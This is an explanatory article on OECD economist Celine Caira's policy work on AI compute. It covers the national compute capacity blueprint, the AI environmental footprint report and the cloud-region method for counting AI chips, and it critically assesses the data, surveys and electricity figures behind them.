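# Celine Caira's OECD Work on AI Compute, Generative AI and AI Futures

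## Who is Celine Caira, and what is her role at the OECD?

Celine Caira is an economist and policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. She works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, mostly on the computing equipment AI needs, known as "AI compute".

Caira is credited in three publications on AI compute. She led the drafting of the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a planning guide for governments. She also co-led the OECD's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (2022), usually known by its subtitle, the AI footprint. With Lehdonvirta, Wu and two others, she co-wrote *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), which presents a way to count where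 the large cloud companies rent out AI chips. The first two appeared under the OECD's name, so it is harder than usual to say what she herself thinks.

### Career and present post

Caira came to AI from public policy. According to her undated OECD staff profile, *Celine Caira*, she has a bachelor's degree in political science, economics and French from McGill University, a master's in public policy and governance from the Munk School in Toronto, and a certificate from Oxford's Saïd Business School. She has worked for federal, provincial and municipal governments, NGOs and several United Nations bodies, including the World Intellectual Property Organization.

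Before joining the OECD, Caira was a senior policy adviser to Canada's federal innovation minister. Her work there included industrial policy, foreign investment, venture capital, intellectual property and the economic recovery from COVID-19, which means she was in the minister's office in 2020 or soon after. By 2022 she was leading the drafting of OECD reports.

As of 18 February 2026, Celine Caira was an economist and policy analyst in the OECD's Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies, part of its Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. This description comes from the speaker list for *AI infrastructure and the green transition* (2026), an online roundtable held by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and public investment. She then coordinated the analytical work on AI compute, analysed venture capital investment in AI start-ups and reviewed individual countries'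 AI policies. The older staff profile gives the same job title but places her in an "AI Unit".

### How an OECD report comes about

Celine Caira belongs to the OECD Secretariat, the staff who write the organisation's reports on AI. Outside experts advise on the reports, and a committee of government delegates approves the text. The two reports of 2022 and 2023 needed that approval to appear in their published form.

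The committee is the Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024. Its Working Party on AI Governance, set up in early 2022, oversees and directs the AI part of the committee's programme. According to the OECD, the working party's members are mainly national officials who run AI policy in their own countries.

The outside experts have much less formal power. In its terms of reference, the OECD (2024) describes them as unpaid volunteers whose groups are not official bodies and cannot issue guidance on the organisation's behalf. Each group seeks full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a text. Failing that, it can settle for "rough consensus", where a minority objects but more than half agree. If it reaches neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally. The Secretariat then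 takes its draft to the working party and the committee.

Those rules date from July 2024, after Caira's two reports, but both reports followed the same sequence, according to their forewords. The Secretariat prepared each paper in consultation with an expert group. The committee then approved and declassified the footprint report on 28 September 2022 and the blueprint on 23 December 2022. Advisers from the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative with its own member governments, also contributed to the footprint report. According to a notice at the front, the contents come from the Partnership's participating experts, and its members do not necessarily share their views.

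Readers therefore can't tell from the published text whether a given sentence in the blueprint started with Caira, with one of the roughly fifty people thanked for input and review, or with a ministry that wanted softer wording. A lead drafter surely has a large say in how a report is organized and which evidence goes in, so the blueprint is a good guide to what Caira worked on and how, but not to her opinions. Its recommendations belong to the OECD.

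The OECD publishes the footprint report as a policy paper and *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* as a working paper under its authors' names. Caira has also co-signed two posts on the OECD's AI blog, one in November 2022 on AI and the environment and one in March 2024 on AI policy and women in Africa. The blog carries a disclaimer that the opinions are solely the authors' own, so the posts are closer to a statement of her views than either report, though she shares the first with three other people and the second with six.

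The credits for the three compute works are as follows.

| Work | Caira's credit | Others credited alongside her |
|---|---|---|
| OECD footprint report, 2022 | With Kirnberger, "led the report development and drafting" | Johannes Leon Kirnberger, consultant on AI and climate (co-lead); Karine Perset, OECD ("input") |
| OECD blueprint, 2023 | "led the report development and drafting" | Lennart Heim, Centre for the Governance of AI ("contribution"); Karine Perset, OECD ("input") |
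| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025 | Fourth of five named authors | Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu, Zoe Jay Hawkins, Lucia Russo |

The wording for the two reports makes it unusually clear who wrote them. The cloud paper's author list is less informative, because the order of names does not show who designed the method and who did the counting. The OECD produced that paper with researchers from Oxford University Innovation, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*.

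### The Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate

Both reports are based on the work of one advisory body, the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate (OECD.AI is the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public site for AI data and analysis). The OECD created the group in late 2020, at first calling it a task force, because it thought policy makers had paid less attention to computing hardware than to data and algorithms. The group was to help build a basic framework for measuring the supply of AI computing in each country and comparing countries. Its remit also covered environmental effects.

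At the time of the blueprint, the group had three co-chairs: Keith Strier, a vice president at the chip company NVIDIA; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath, deputy director of economic security at the British government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Heath had taken over from Jennifer Tyldesley, who held the same government post. Sana Khareghani, former head of the UK Office for AI, and Satoshi Matsuoka, director of Japan's RIKEN Centre for Computational Science, were co-chairs from October 2021 to early 2022. Other contributors included officials from many governments, university researchers, and staff of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

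NVIDIA, which sells the chips in question, and the cloud companies in the group stand to gain from a study that urges governments to take computing capacity more seriously. But these firms also hold much of the data that the OECD lacked, and often treat it as a trade secret, so a group without them would have known less. Under the OECD's 2024 rules, experts must set aside their employers' interests and may withdraw from a discussion where there is a conflict. Government approval is a further, loose check, since a delegate can object to a sentence but is unlikely to redo the analysis behind it.

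According to the OECD, the group met online every three to four weeks from April 2021, which would mean 13 to 17 meetings in the first year. But the same document reports eight meetings on defining AI compute between April 2021 and April 2022. The other meetings may have dealt with other business, or the group may have met less often than planned. By July 2024, all the OECD's AI expert groups normally met by video call for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks.

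Caira leads the group's "coordination and analytical work", according to her staff profile, while *Celine Caira*, from the Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment, says she "helps to manage" the group. Both descriptions fit her role in the Secretariat, which writes the agendas, keeps the records and drafts the reports. She was never listed among the co-chairs. Under the 2024 rules, a co-chair spends three to five hours a month preparing meetings, and also moderates the sessions and helps to set the direction.

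The group still exists, but its name has changed. The OECD's older description, *AI Compute and the Environment*, describes the group as gathering data on the energy consumption of AI computing. The newer version, *AI Compute*, calls it the "Expert Group on AI Compute" and omits the passage about energy data, although the opening line still mentions environmental impact. The OECD's profile of one member, *Verena Weber*, uses a third name, "Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience". None of these descriptions is dated, so the order of the last two names is uncertain. Caira's duties as of February 2026 included work on compute "measurement, efficiency and resilience", so the longest name may be the latest. The OECD still draws participants from governments, chip and server makers, cloud providers, data centre operators, consultancies and universities.

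### What "AI compute" means

The group needed a definition of AI compute before it could measure anything, and no standard one existed. After its eight meetings, a public survey and interviews with more than 25 experts, it defined AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that efficiently support specialised AI workloads and applications. Both the OECD's footprint report and the blueprint use this definition.

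A "stack" here is a set of layers that work together. To run an AI model, a processor needs memory and storage for the data, a network to connect it to other processors, and software to divide up the work. "Specialised" refers mainly to the chips. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, carry out many calculations at once, so they suit the arithmetic of modern AI far better than ordinary processors do. "Efficiently" refers to both time and energy. The equipment may be in a data centre, rented as a cloud service, or built into a phone or other device.

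The definition works well as an explanation for ministers but is a loose basis for counting. It sets no threshold for how specialised or efficient a machine must be, and the group deliberately made it broad enough to cover everything from the largest computing clusters to a data scientist's laptop. Many big machines are also used for jobs other than AI, such as scientific modelling. The OECD acknowledged that nobody had defined a single unit that covers all AI compute. The group called its definition a working one, open to refinement.

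### Training and inference

AI systems based on machine learning use compute for training and inference. A neural network, the most common kind of modern AI model, contains a large number of adjustable values called weights and biases, and training sets them by repeatedly running data through the network. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its values fixed, to calculate an output from a new input in a single forward pass. The blueprint's examples of inference are a Google search and a question to Siri or Alexa. They are somewhat dated because the committee approved the text less than a month after ChatGPT came out.

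One training run takes far more compute than one inference. Training processes each piece of data many times and needs a lot of memory to keep the data within reach of the processors. Developers therefore usually train models on large central machines, while some kinds of inference can run on a phone.

Over the whole life of a system, though, inference can use more compute than training, because developers train a model only a few times and its users run it constantly. Suppose a full training run takes T units of compute, the developer does n runs, and each use of the model takes c units. Inference overtakes training once the number of uses, N, satisfies N × c > n × T. As an invented example, if a training run needs ten million times the compute of one answer and the developer does three runs, inference overtakes training after thirty million answers. A popular service would reach that number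 quickly, but a research model that only a handful of people try might never reach it.

The OECD holds that inference typically needs more compute in total than training, but the only spending figures it gives support this weakly. An unnamed large cloud provider estimated that business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on training AI models and 4 to 4.5% on running them. Those ranges overlap, measure money rather than calculations, and cover only one company's customers. Re-training also complicates the comparison. A developer can adapt a general image-recognition model to recognise cats for much less than the cost of training a new one, and it is then unclear which system the original training should be counted towards.

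The distinction matters to governments because a country whose firms and hospitals only want to use AI can manage with different equipment from one that wants to train its own large models.

### The compute divide

The group called unequal access to this equipment a compute divide. The divide can exist within a country, typically between private companies that can afford the newest systems and universities that cannot, or between advanced and emerging economies. In both cases, the concern is that those who lack compute will miss out on building complex models and on the productivity gains that the OECD expects from them.

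The OECD had fairly direct evidence of the divide between companies and universities from a dataset of milestone machine-learning systems going back decades. Industry increasingly supplies the compute for the largest of these systems. The dataset is tilted somewhat toward industry, because its compilers attributed a system to industry whenever its authors had ties to both sectors, reasoning that such teams prefer to use company machines. But this choice could explain the trend only if there were a great many joint projects.

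The divide between countries was harder to document. The group attributed it partly to governments being unable to make informed decisions about investment. That is plausible, but a shortage of money or chips would produce the same gap even in a well-informed country. Researchers would need to know how much AI compute each country has to tell these explanations apart, and in 2023 the OECD concluded that no country had sufficient data on its own capacity.

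## How can a country find out how much AI compute it has and needs?

According to the OECD's blueprint, a government that wants to close this gap has to answer three questions: how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs to carry out its national AI strategy, and how it compares with other countries. The second question is the hardest. It is also the most useful, because whether a country has enough compute depends on its plans, not on how much its neighbours have.

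### The blueprint's checklist

The blueprint groups the work under three headings, each with its own components and a list of questions for officials.

| Heading | Components | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Availability and use, now and in future | How much of the country's general-purpose computing can run AI? |
| Effectiveness | People, policy, innovation, access | Does the country have enough people with the skills to use the machines? |
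| Resilience | Security and sovereignty, sustainability | What are the trade-offs between sourcing compute at home and abroad? |

To measure capacity, officials first survey the supply of large computing clusters, cloud services, and phones and other devices that can run AI locally. They note who provides each and how much of it users can access. Then they estimate demand by sector, by type of application, and separately for training and inference. Finally, they forecast supply and demand and keep monitoring both, including the share of existing machines that will soon be obsolete.

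The other two headings cover reasons a good total might mislead. A country can own excellent machines and use them badly because it lacks engineers or because rules and prices keep researchers out. It can also have enough compute today and lose it if a supplier fails, a foreign government intervenes or the electricity grid cannot meet demand.

All this is sensible, but the blueprint is a checklist that gives no method for converting an AI strategy into a quantity of compute. The closest it comes is an annex of possible indicators, which includes the expected number of inferences in each field of application. A hypothetical health service that plans to run ten million scans a year through a model could multiply that number by the compute each scan takes. A government could then add up such figures across the public sector. The OECD leaves this calculation to others, and few governments would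 have the data for it.

Another suggested indicator, the share of time that a cluster is in use, is hard to interpret. A low figure may mean that the country has too much compute or that too few people know how to use it. A figure near 100% doesn't show how many researchers gave up because of the queue.

### Scale up or scale out

A country's compute needs also depend on what it wants AI for. It can "scale up" by investing in a few large systems that can train the biggest and most complex models, for instance in precision medicine or self-driving vehicles. It can also "scale out" by investing in many smaller systems so that more students, researchers and firms can work with AI. The OECD's examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where several universities have small AI clusters built with government support. The OECD adds that even a good laptop can do useful work without the overheads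 of a data centre.

The choice matters because separate supercomputers can't share a single job, so ten small ones can't train what one large machine with the same total speed can.

The blueprint uses two invented countries to show how planning might work. The first is an emerging economy with good telecommunications, few data centres and a low level of science and engineering education. Its officials might look at how to use compute located elsewhere, find partners to help train the workforce, and plan for basic capacity at home. The second is an advanced economy with many data centres and a well-educated workforce. Its officials might check whether local businesses can access existing compute, and then "double down" on past investment. The blueprint does not assign a policy to either country, but the first seems closer to scaling out and the second to scaling up.

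Neither of the blueprint's two invented countries finds that it already has enough compute. The blueprint would be more convincing as a needs assessment if one of them had decided to spend the money on something else.

### Why the Top500 gives two different leaders

The Top500 is a ready-made source for the third question, the comparison with other countries, but it is easy to misuse. Its compilers have published this list of the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. They rank machines by Linpack, a test of how fast a computer solves a set of linear equations.

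On the November 2022 list, China had 162 of the 500 machines, or 32%, and the United States had 127, or 25%. The OECD then added up the maximum speeds that each country's machines had achieved in the test. By that measure, the United States had 44% of the total, Japan 13% and China 11%, so China ranked first by number of machines but third by total speed.

Dividing each country's share of performance by its share of machines gives about 1.7 for the United States and 0.34 for China, so the average American machine on the list was roughly five times as fast as the average Chinese one. Japan overtook China in total performance with only 31 machines.

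Both rankings are correct, and which one is relevant depends on the policy. The number of machines shows roughly how widely a country has spread its computing, which matters for scaling out. Total performance is a better measure for scaling up, though it overstates the capacity of a country with many mid-range machines. For the largest jobs, the most powerful single machine is what matters, and in November 2022 that was Frontier, in the United States.

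Neither figure measures AI compute. The list does not separate machines suited to AI from those built for weather models or physics, and owners enter their machines voluntarily. It also covers mainly scientific computers, while companies have trained most of the recent well-known models on private clusters and commercial clouds. The OECD rightly calls its charts illustrative.

Other publications use the numbers without always repeating the warnings, though. Two of the indexes in the OECD's inventory of existing data, Tortoise Media's *Global AI Index* and Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index*, draw on the Top500 for their infrastructure scores. A later academic paper on the geography of AI compute repeats the OECD's shares by number of machines but leaves out the shares by performance.

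### What 118 people told the Expert Group

The Expert Group also surveyed organisations online in March and April 2022, targeting people who already knew something about AI compute. The OECD reports 118 complete responses, but in the notes to its charts, the 118 are people who completed the survey "partially or fully", and many of them skipped questions.

Of the 78 respondents who answered the question on measurement, 27% said their organisation measured how much AI compute it had. Another 22% occasionally used some metrics, 31% had none, and 20% did not know. Of 77 respondents, 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute and 30% did not. Cost was the top barrier in 44% of the 108 answers to the question on barriers, expertise in 20% and availability in 13%.

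Those percentages represent 21 organisations that measured their compute and 40 that had trouble getting it. Even in a random sample of this size, the 27% could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Of the respondents, 64% worked for organisations with more than 250 people, and 24% were in the United States, compared with 5% in Asia and 2% in Africa.

The result on measurement is still useful, because it probably overstates how many organisations measure their AI compute properly. People who follow AI compute closely enough to fill in such a survey probably work for organisations that measure it more than most. If only about a quarter of those organisations measured it properly, the share among all organisations was surely lower.

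The 52% is weaker evidence, because people who cannot get enough compute have more reason to answer a survey about it. The true share could be well below half. The 44% for cost is not the share of organisations in difficulty, since far more people named a barrier than reported any trouble. It does suggest that these users worried more about price than shortage in early 2022, but that was before ChatGPT and the rush for chips that followed, so the order may be different today.

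### Counting cloud regions

Surveys and supercomputer lists miss the commercial cloud, where a university or small firm is most likely to rent AI chips. The 2025 working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, including Caira, covers this part of the supply.

The method counts cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. Customers choose a region when they rent computing, so providers have to publish which regions exist and which chips each one offers. According to the OECD, researchers collect this information from the providers' websites and customer screens, record the types of AI chip available in each region, and add up the results by country. The method is inexpensive, and anyone can check the results.

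The method covers nine providers that account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, a trade-press summary, lists them as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google from the United States; Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei from China; and OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale from Europe.

The results the OECD published with the paper are older and narrower than this suggests. They come from an October 2023 pilot that covered only the three American and three Chinese companies. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins reported the pilot in full in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), which Caira did not co-write.

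The pilot covered five types of NVIDIA chip. It classed the A100, launched in 2020, and the H100, launched in 2023, as relevant to training advanced models, and the V100, from 2017, as better suited to inference. The other two, the H800 and A800, were versions made for the Chinese market, and no region offered them. The pilot placed a country in the "Compute North" if at least one of its regions offered an A100 or H100, in the "Compute South" if it had nothing better than a V100, and otherwise in the "Compute Desert".

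The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 101 of those regions offered at least one of the AI chips they looked for. The Compute North had 17 economies, including China, India and Singapore, and the Compute South had 13. Most of the world fell into the Compute Desert, including nine economies that had cloud regions without these chips. Among OECD members, 13 had chips for training, while Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Türkiye had chips for inference only. The remaining members had neither.

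The comparison between China and the United States turns on the choice of indicator here too, just as it did with supercomputers.

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top500 machines, November 2022 | 162 | 127 |
| Share of Top500 performance, November 2022 | 11% | 44% |
| Cloud regions with any of the chips, October 2023 | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with the A100 | 9 | 18 |
| Regions with the H100 | 0 | 8 |

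The two countries together had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips. In one passage, OODA Loop wrongly describes this as "nearly half of global public-cloud regions", but they had only about a third of all 187 public-cloud regions.

The OECD has since automated the count for its AI Policy Observatory, using software that queries the providers' systems on a regular schedule. The OECD now counts availability zones, which are smaller divisions of a region, and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which the pilot left out. It sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those of no use for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

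The new count covers seven providers. It includes Baidu but, for now, excludes Huawei, OVH and Hetzner. Because the unit, chips and companies differ from those behind the 2023 figures, the difference between those figures and today's does not measure growth.

The top tier is also so broad that it includes both the A100, from 2020, and the much newer B300, so a country whose clouds stopped buying chips years ago can look as well equipped as one that kept up. The OECD also presents results partly as the share of a country's zones in each tier, which favours small countries. In the pilot's data, Israel, with a single region, would have scored 100% for training chips, more than the United States.

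### Chips, private clusters and owners

The count shows whether customers can rent a given type of chip in a country, but not how many of those chips are there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not get the quantities because cloud companies treat them as highly confidential, so they interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies. None of the experts would or could give a figure, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The researchers conclude that real numbers would more likely widen the gaps they found than close them.

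That is a fair reply about the American lead, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know whether Italy has more AI compute than Sweden, since each had one region with the A100. According to TIME, the authors consider their map the closest public estimate of where the most advanced chips are. It may well be, but a government should not use it to measure capacity in a budget request.

The omission of private clusters is at least as serious. In 2024 Meta announced plans for 340,000 NVIDIA chips, none of which would appear in a count of public cloud regions. The paper argues that much frontier training happens on the large clouds, that the cloud is open to many more users, and that companies may later rent out clusters they built for themselves. These are good reasons to study the cloud, but a count of cloud regions still leaves out part of a country's compute.

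The pilot counted one cloud region in Finland, and it had no AI chips, so Finland belongs to the Compute Desert. Yet Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors, which the same authors describe as a possible serious alternative to the commercial cloud.

The blueprint leaves each government to decide whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign company owns it or when it is located in another country. Both questions would arise if, for example, a French hospital ran its AI on an American company's computers in Frankfurt. The OECD suggests that compute could be considered "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic law.

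The cloud count assigns compute to the country where the data centre is located. Location matters in practice because a nearby data centre responds faster and brings some local investment, and the government can inspect it or set conditions for its use. But more than one country's law may apply to the same data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can demand data that a US company holds, wherever the data centre is.

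Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who worked on the pilot, acknowledged that it left out companies' nationality, and addressed this in a second paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). They separate three things: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They found that which countries have "compute sovereignty" depends on which of these levels is considered. Very few countries could qualify at the chip level because a single company makes nearly all the chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* notes. A country can rank high on the OECD's map and still depend on foreign companies for its data centres and the chips in them.

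### Advice from a chip seller?

NVIDIA's role as a co-chair of the Expert Group looks more awkward now that governments are themselves customers. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* describes a "sprawling commercial market" in which NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell products meant to give countries more control over their AI.

The group's make-up was a safeguard, as was the approval by government delegates. Its February 2023 membership list has 16 people from business, including two from NVIDIA, compared with about 25 in government delegations.

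The text only partly supports the suspicion. It doesn't recommend any purchase, brand or spending target. It tells officials to consider renting compute abroad, to use laptops where those are enough, and to look for more efficient software, which would reduce the need for chips. Its example of efficient software is work by the start-up MosaicML, whose chief scientist was advising the group, so NVIDIA was not the only firm with ties to it.

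If the sellers influenced the blueprint, they probably influenced its premise that countries risk having too little compute. The blueprint includes no question about the cost of having too much, though a group chaired by budget officials would likely have added one. The call to find out what compute exists is easier to accept, because people with no chips to sell make it too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also sees an urgent need to better understand how the availability of compute affects AI.

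### Who has used the blueprint?

The OECD itself has made the clearest use of the blueprint so far. It presents the cloud count as a way to put the blueprint's data collection framework into practice. Researchers have also cited the blueprint, mostly for its supercomputer figures and its survey of national programmes.

It is much harder to find a government that used the blueprint. Several countries have announced large investments in compute since 2023, and some of the announcements resemble the blueprint's advice, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Canada assessed its needs for digital research infrastructure in 2020, the United States legislated for a national AI research resource the same year, and Britain launched its review of compute in 2022. All three came before the blueprint, which mentions them as examples. Unless a plan from 2025 or 2026 names the blueprint as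 a basis, the simplest explanation is that governments and the OECD were responding to the same events.

Direct criticism of the blueprint is just as scarce, but two later arguments are relevant to it. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries map their dependencies at every layer, from minerals and energy to applications, and manage them through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. The blueprint lists supply chains as one item under resilience. The Brookings priorities look more realistic for most countries, because they will never make their own chips and can only choose whom to depend on.

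The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2033, but the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, objects that EU initiatives focus almost entirely on training clusters and overlook inference. Planners who had followed the OECD's earlier advice to estimate training and inference needs separately would have noticed this gap early.

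## How does her work measure the environmental footprint of AI?

The blueprint lists sustainability as one component of resilience. The OECD had already covered the subject at length in its November 2022 footprint report, which Caira co-led. The report sorts AI's environmental effects into types, lists indicators for each and collects estimates made by others, but it contains no new measurement of AI's footprint. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI that worked on the project, describes the result as an overview of "existing and emerging proxies, indicators, metrics, and tools".

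The Global Partnership on AI took part through Project RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment). Its co-chairs were Raja Chatila of Sorbonne Université, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University. In 2021 the Partnership had published advice on how governments could use AI against climate change, while the OECD's Expert Group had started with hardware. That probably helps explain why the report covers both the environmental footprint of running AI and its possible benefits.

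### Direct and indirect impacts

The OECD separates the direct impacts of making, transporting, running and discarding AI computing equipment from the indirect impacts of what people use AI for. It took this distinction from a 2001 report Berkhout and Hertin wrote for it on information technology in general. They further divided indirect impacts into changes in how an economy works, such as calls replacing travel, and changes in how much people consume as the economy grows.

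Direct impacts are nearly always harmful. One exception is a data centre's waste heat, which can warm a greenhouse or supply a local heating network, though it is usually below 35°C and too cool for most other uses.

AI's indirect impacts can help or harm the environment. AI can help a city find leaks in its water pipes, but it can also help a company find oil and gas, which may raise emissions even if drilling becomes more efficient.

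For indirect impacts, the OECD suggests only one indicator, the net effect, which compares the energy, water, carbon and other resources that an application saves with those it uses. The savings depend on what would have happened without the AI. If a city's engineers would have found a leak a month later, the AI saved only one month of leaked water. Savings can also shrink through a rebound effect, when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it.

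The report cites three consultancies on AI's possible environmental benefits. Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI could help eliminate 2.6 to 5.3 gigatonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, while PwC estimated 2.4 gigatonnes by the same year. Capgemini expected a 16% reduction by 2025. The OECD warns that the methods differ and that firms often do not disclose them. All three firms also sell advice on adopting AI, so their estimates are weak evidence that the benefits will outweigh the environmental harm.

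### Indicators for each stage

The OECD divides direct impacts into four stages and proposes indicators for each.

| Stage | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Production | Emissions, in total and per unit (such as per dollar of revenue); share of renewable energy; share of recycled or renewable materials |
| Transport | Emissions, in total and per unit; share of low-carbon or renewable energy |
| Operation: energy | Electricity use; renewable electricity use; power usage effectiveness |
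| Operation: emissions | Emissions, in total and per unit; emissions from the site's energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses |
| Operation: water | Water withdrawn, consumed and discharged; withdrawal per unit; litres per kilowatt-hour |
| End of life | Tonnes of electronic waste; recycling rate; disposal efficiency; share going to landfill |

Only the operation stage had indicators specific to AI, and those covered just energy and emissions. For the other three stages, the OECD found figures for computing and communications equipment as a whole. This equipment accounts for about 12 million tonnes of electronic waste a year, a quarter of the world total, but nobody had worked out AI's share. Transport matters least, at below 5% of an AI system's lifetime emissions in the few available estimates and below 1% in some.

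The operating data was weakest on water, since only a third to a half of data centre operators compiled and reported their water use. National totals are also a poor guide to the impact. American data centres account for less than 1% of the country's water consumption, but many of them cluster in western areas where water is scarce and compete with farms and hospitals for it.

The report mistakenly gives the 2020 emissions of the whole information and communications industry as "700 metric tons" of CO2, or 1.4% of the world total. The intended figure must be 700 million metric tons.

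### A worked example

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The ideal is 1.0, meaning no energy goes to cooling or other overheads. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, which cools its machines with sea water, guarantees a PUE of 1.15.

A hypothetical data centre whose computers use 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, at a PUE of 1.2, would use 10 × 1.2 = 12 GWh across the whole site, or 12 million kilowatt-hours. If the local grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, operating the site would cause 4,800 tonnes of CO2 emissions a year.

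If production accounts for 15% of the total, with transport and disposal left out, operation accounts for the other 85%, so production comes to 4,800 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 847 tonnes. If the site switches to power at 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, operation falls to 600 tonnes, while the emissions from making the equipment stay the same.

| Tonnes of CO2 a year | Power at 0.4 kg/kWh | Power at 0.05 kg/kWh |
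|---|---|---|
| Operation | 4,800 | 600 |
| Production | 847 | 847 |
| Total | 5,647 | 1,447 |
| Production's share | 15% | 59% |

Improving the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would save 400 tonnes on the dirtier grid but only 50 on the cleaner one, where keeping the machines for longer might do more good. An operator that reports only operating emissions would miss this, which is why the OECD wants governments to look at production as well.

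PUE can also be misleading when the power supply doesn't change. If better software cuts the hypothetical site's computing from 10 GWh to 8 GWh and overheads stay at 2 GWh, total use falls from 12 GWh to 10 GWh, but PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.25. The OECD cautions against relying on select indicators such as PUE.

The 15% figure is based on an estimate for all the world's data centres in 2015. Other estimates in the report suggest that production's share could eventually pass 80% as data centres move to carbon-free power. Meta's value chain, which includes making its equipment, rose from 44% of its reported emissions in 2017 to 99% in 2020. Google's rose from 45% in 2016 to over 90% in 2020.

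Those company figures probably exaggerate the shift, though. Google, for example, buys enough renewable energy each year to match its electricity use, but the OECD points out that a data centre under such an arrangement can still draw a good deal of fossil power. Reported operating emissions then fall further than the emissions from the power actually used, which makes emissions from production look larger by comparison.

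### How much of this is AI?

Most available figures cover data centres in general, and the OECD had two rough guides to AI's share. One came from Google, where machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021, a figure given as "about 15%" in the report's summary. The other was the unnamed cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI.

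Google's 15% is a share of energy and the cloud customers' figure is a share of money, so the two can't be combined. Applying Google's share to the 200 to 250 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) that the world's data centres used in 2020 would give at most 30 to 38 TWh for AI. The cloud customers' share would give 14 to 25 TWh. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of proxy, and neither company's customers or workloads necessarily resemble those elsewhere.

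Counting specialised chips would not solve the problem, because about 40% of the cloud customers' AI spending went on platforms with ordinary processors, which also run other software. Phones raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

In the Expert Group's survey, 116 people answered questions about whether they measured environmental impact, how much it influenced them, and whether they wanted outside providers to measure it. Their answers might have added the users' perspective, but the OECD charts them in an annex and does not discuss them in the main text. That seems right, given how unrepresentative the sample was.

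### The five measurement gaps

The report ends with five gaps that the OECD thinks governments and others should close:

1. There are no common standards. Researchers use terms such as "green AI" and "sustainable AI" interchangeably, and reporting requirements vary or are optional.
2. Countries, companies and developers of individual models collect too little data. Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands were among the few countries publishing the electricity use of data centres.
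3. AI is hard to separate from general-purpose computing.
4. Most studies stop at operating energy and emissions, and leave out water, minerals, biodiversity, transport and waste.
5. Experts from advanced economies do most of the analysis, although the OECD expects emerging economies to suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

For the first gap, the OECD recommends a comprehensive international framework and says it could help develop one. It does not rank the five gaps, though a ranking would have been useful because the third limits what anyone can do about the others. For example, a company can follow a perfect reporting standard and still not know which of its servers' emissions to count as AI.

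### What happened to electricity use

The OECD described data centre electricity use as flat, at around 1% of world demand. It relied on International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates of 194 TWh in 2014 and 200 to 250 TWh in 2020. Efficiency gains and a move to very large data centres had offset most of the growth in computing.

That description was probably out of date by the time the report appeared. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports 415 TWh for 2024, after five years of 12% annual growth. At a steady 12%, the 2022 figure would have been roughly 330 TWh.

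Growth has since sped up. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total.

The IEA's projection for 2030 has also risen slightly, from 950 TWh earlier in 2026 to roughly 1,000 TWh in November. The newer figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), so it depends on the policies assumed there.

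| Year | Data centre electricity, TWh | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 200–250 | about 1% |
| 2024 | 415 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | 1.7% |
| 2030, projection cited by the OECD in 2022 | 783 | 2.6% |
| 2030, IEA projection, earlier in 2026 | 950 | about 3% |
| 2030, IEA projection, November 2026 | about 1,000 | – |

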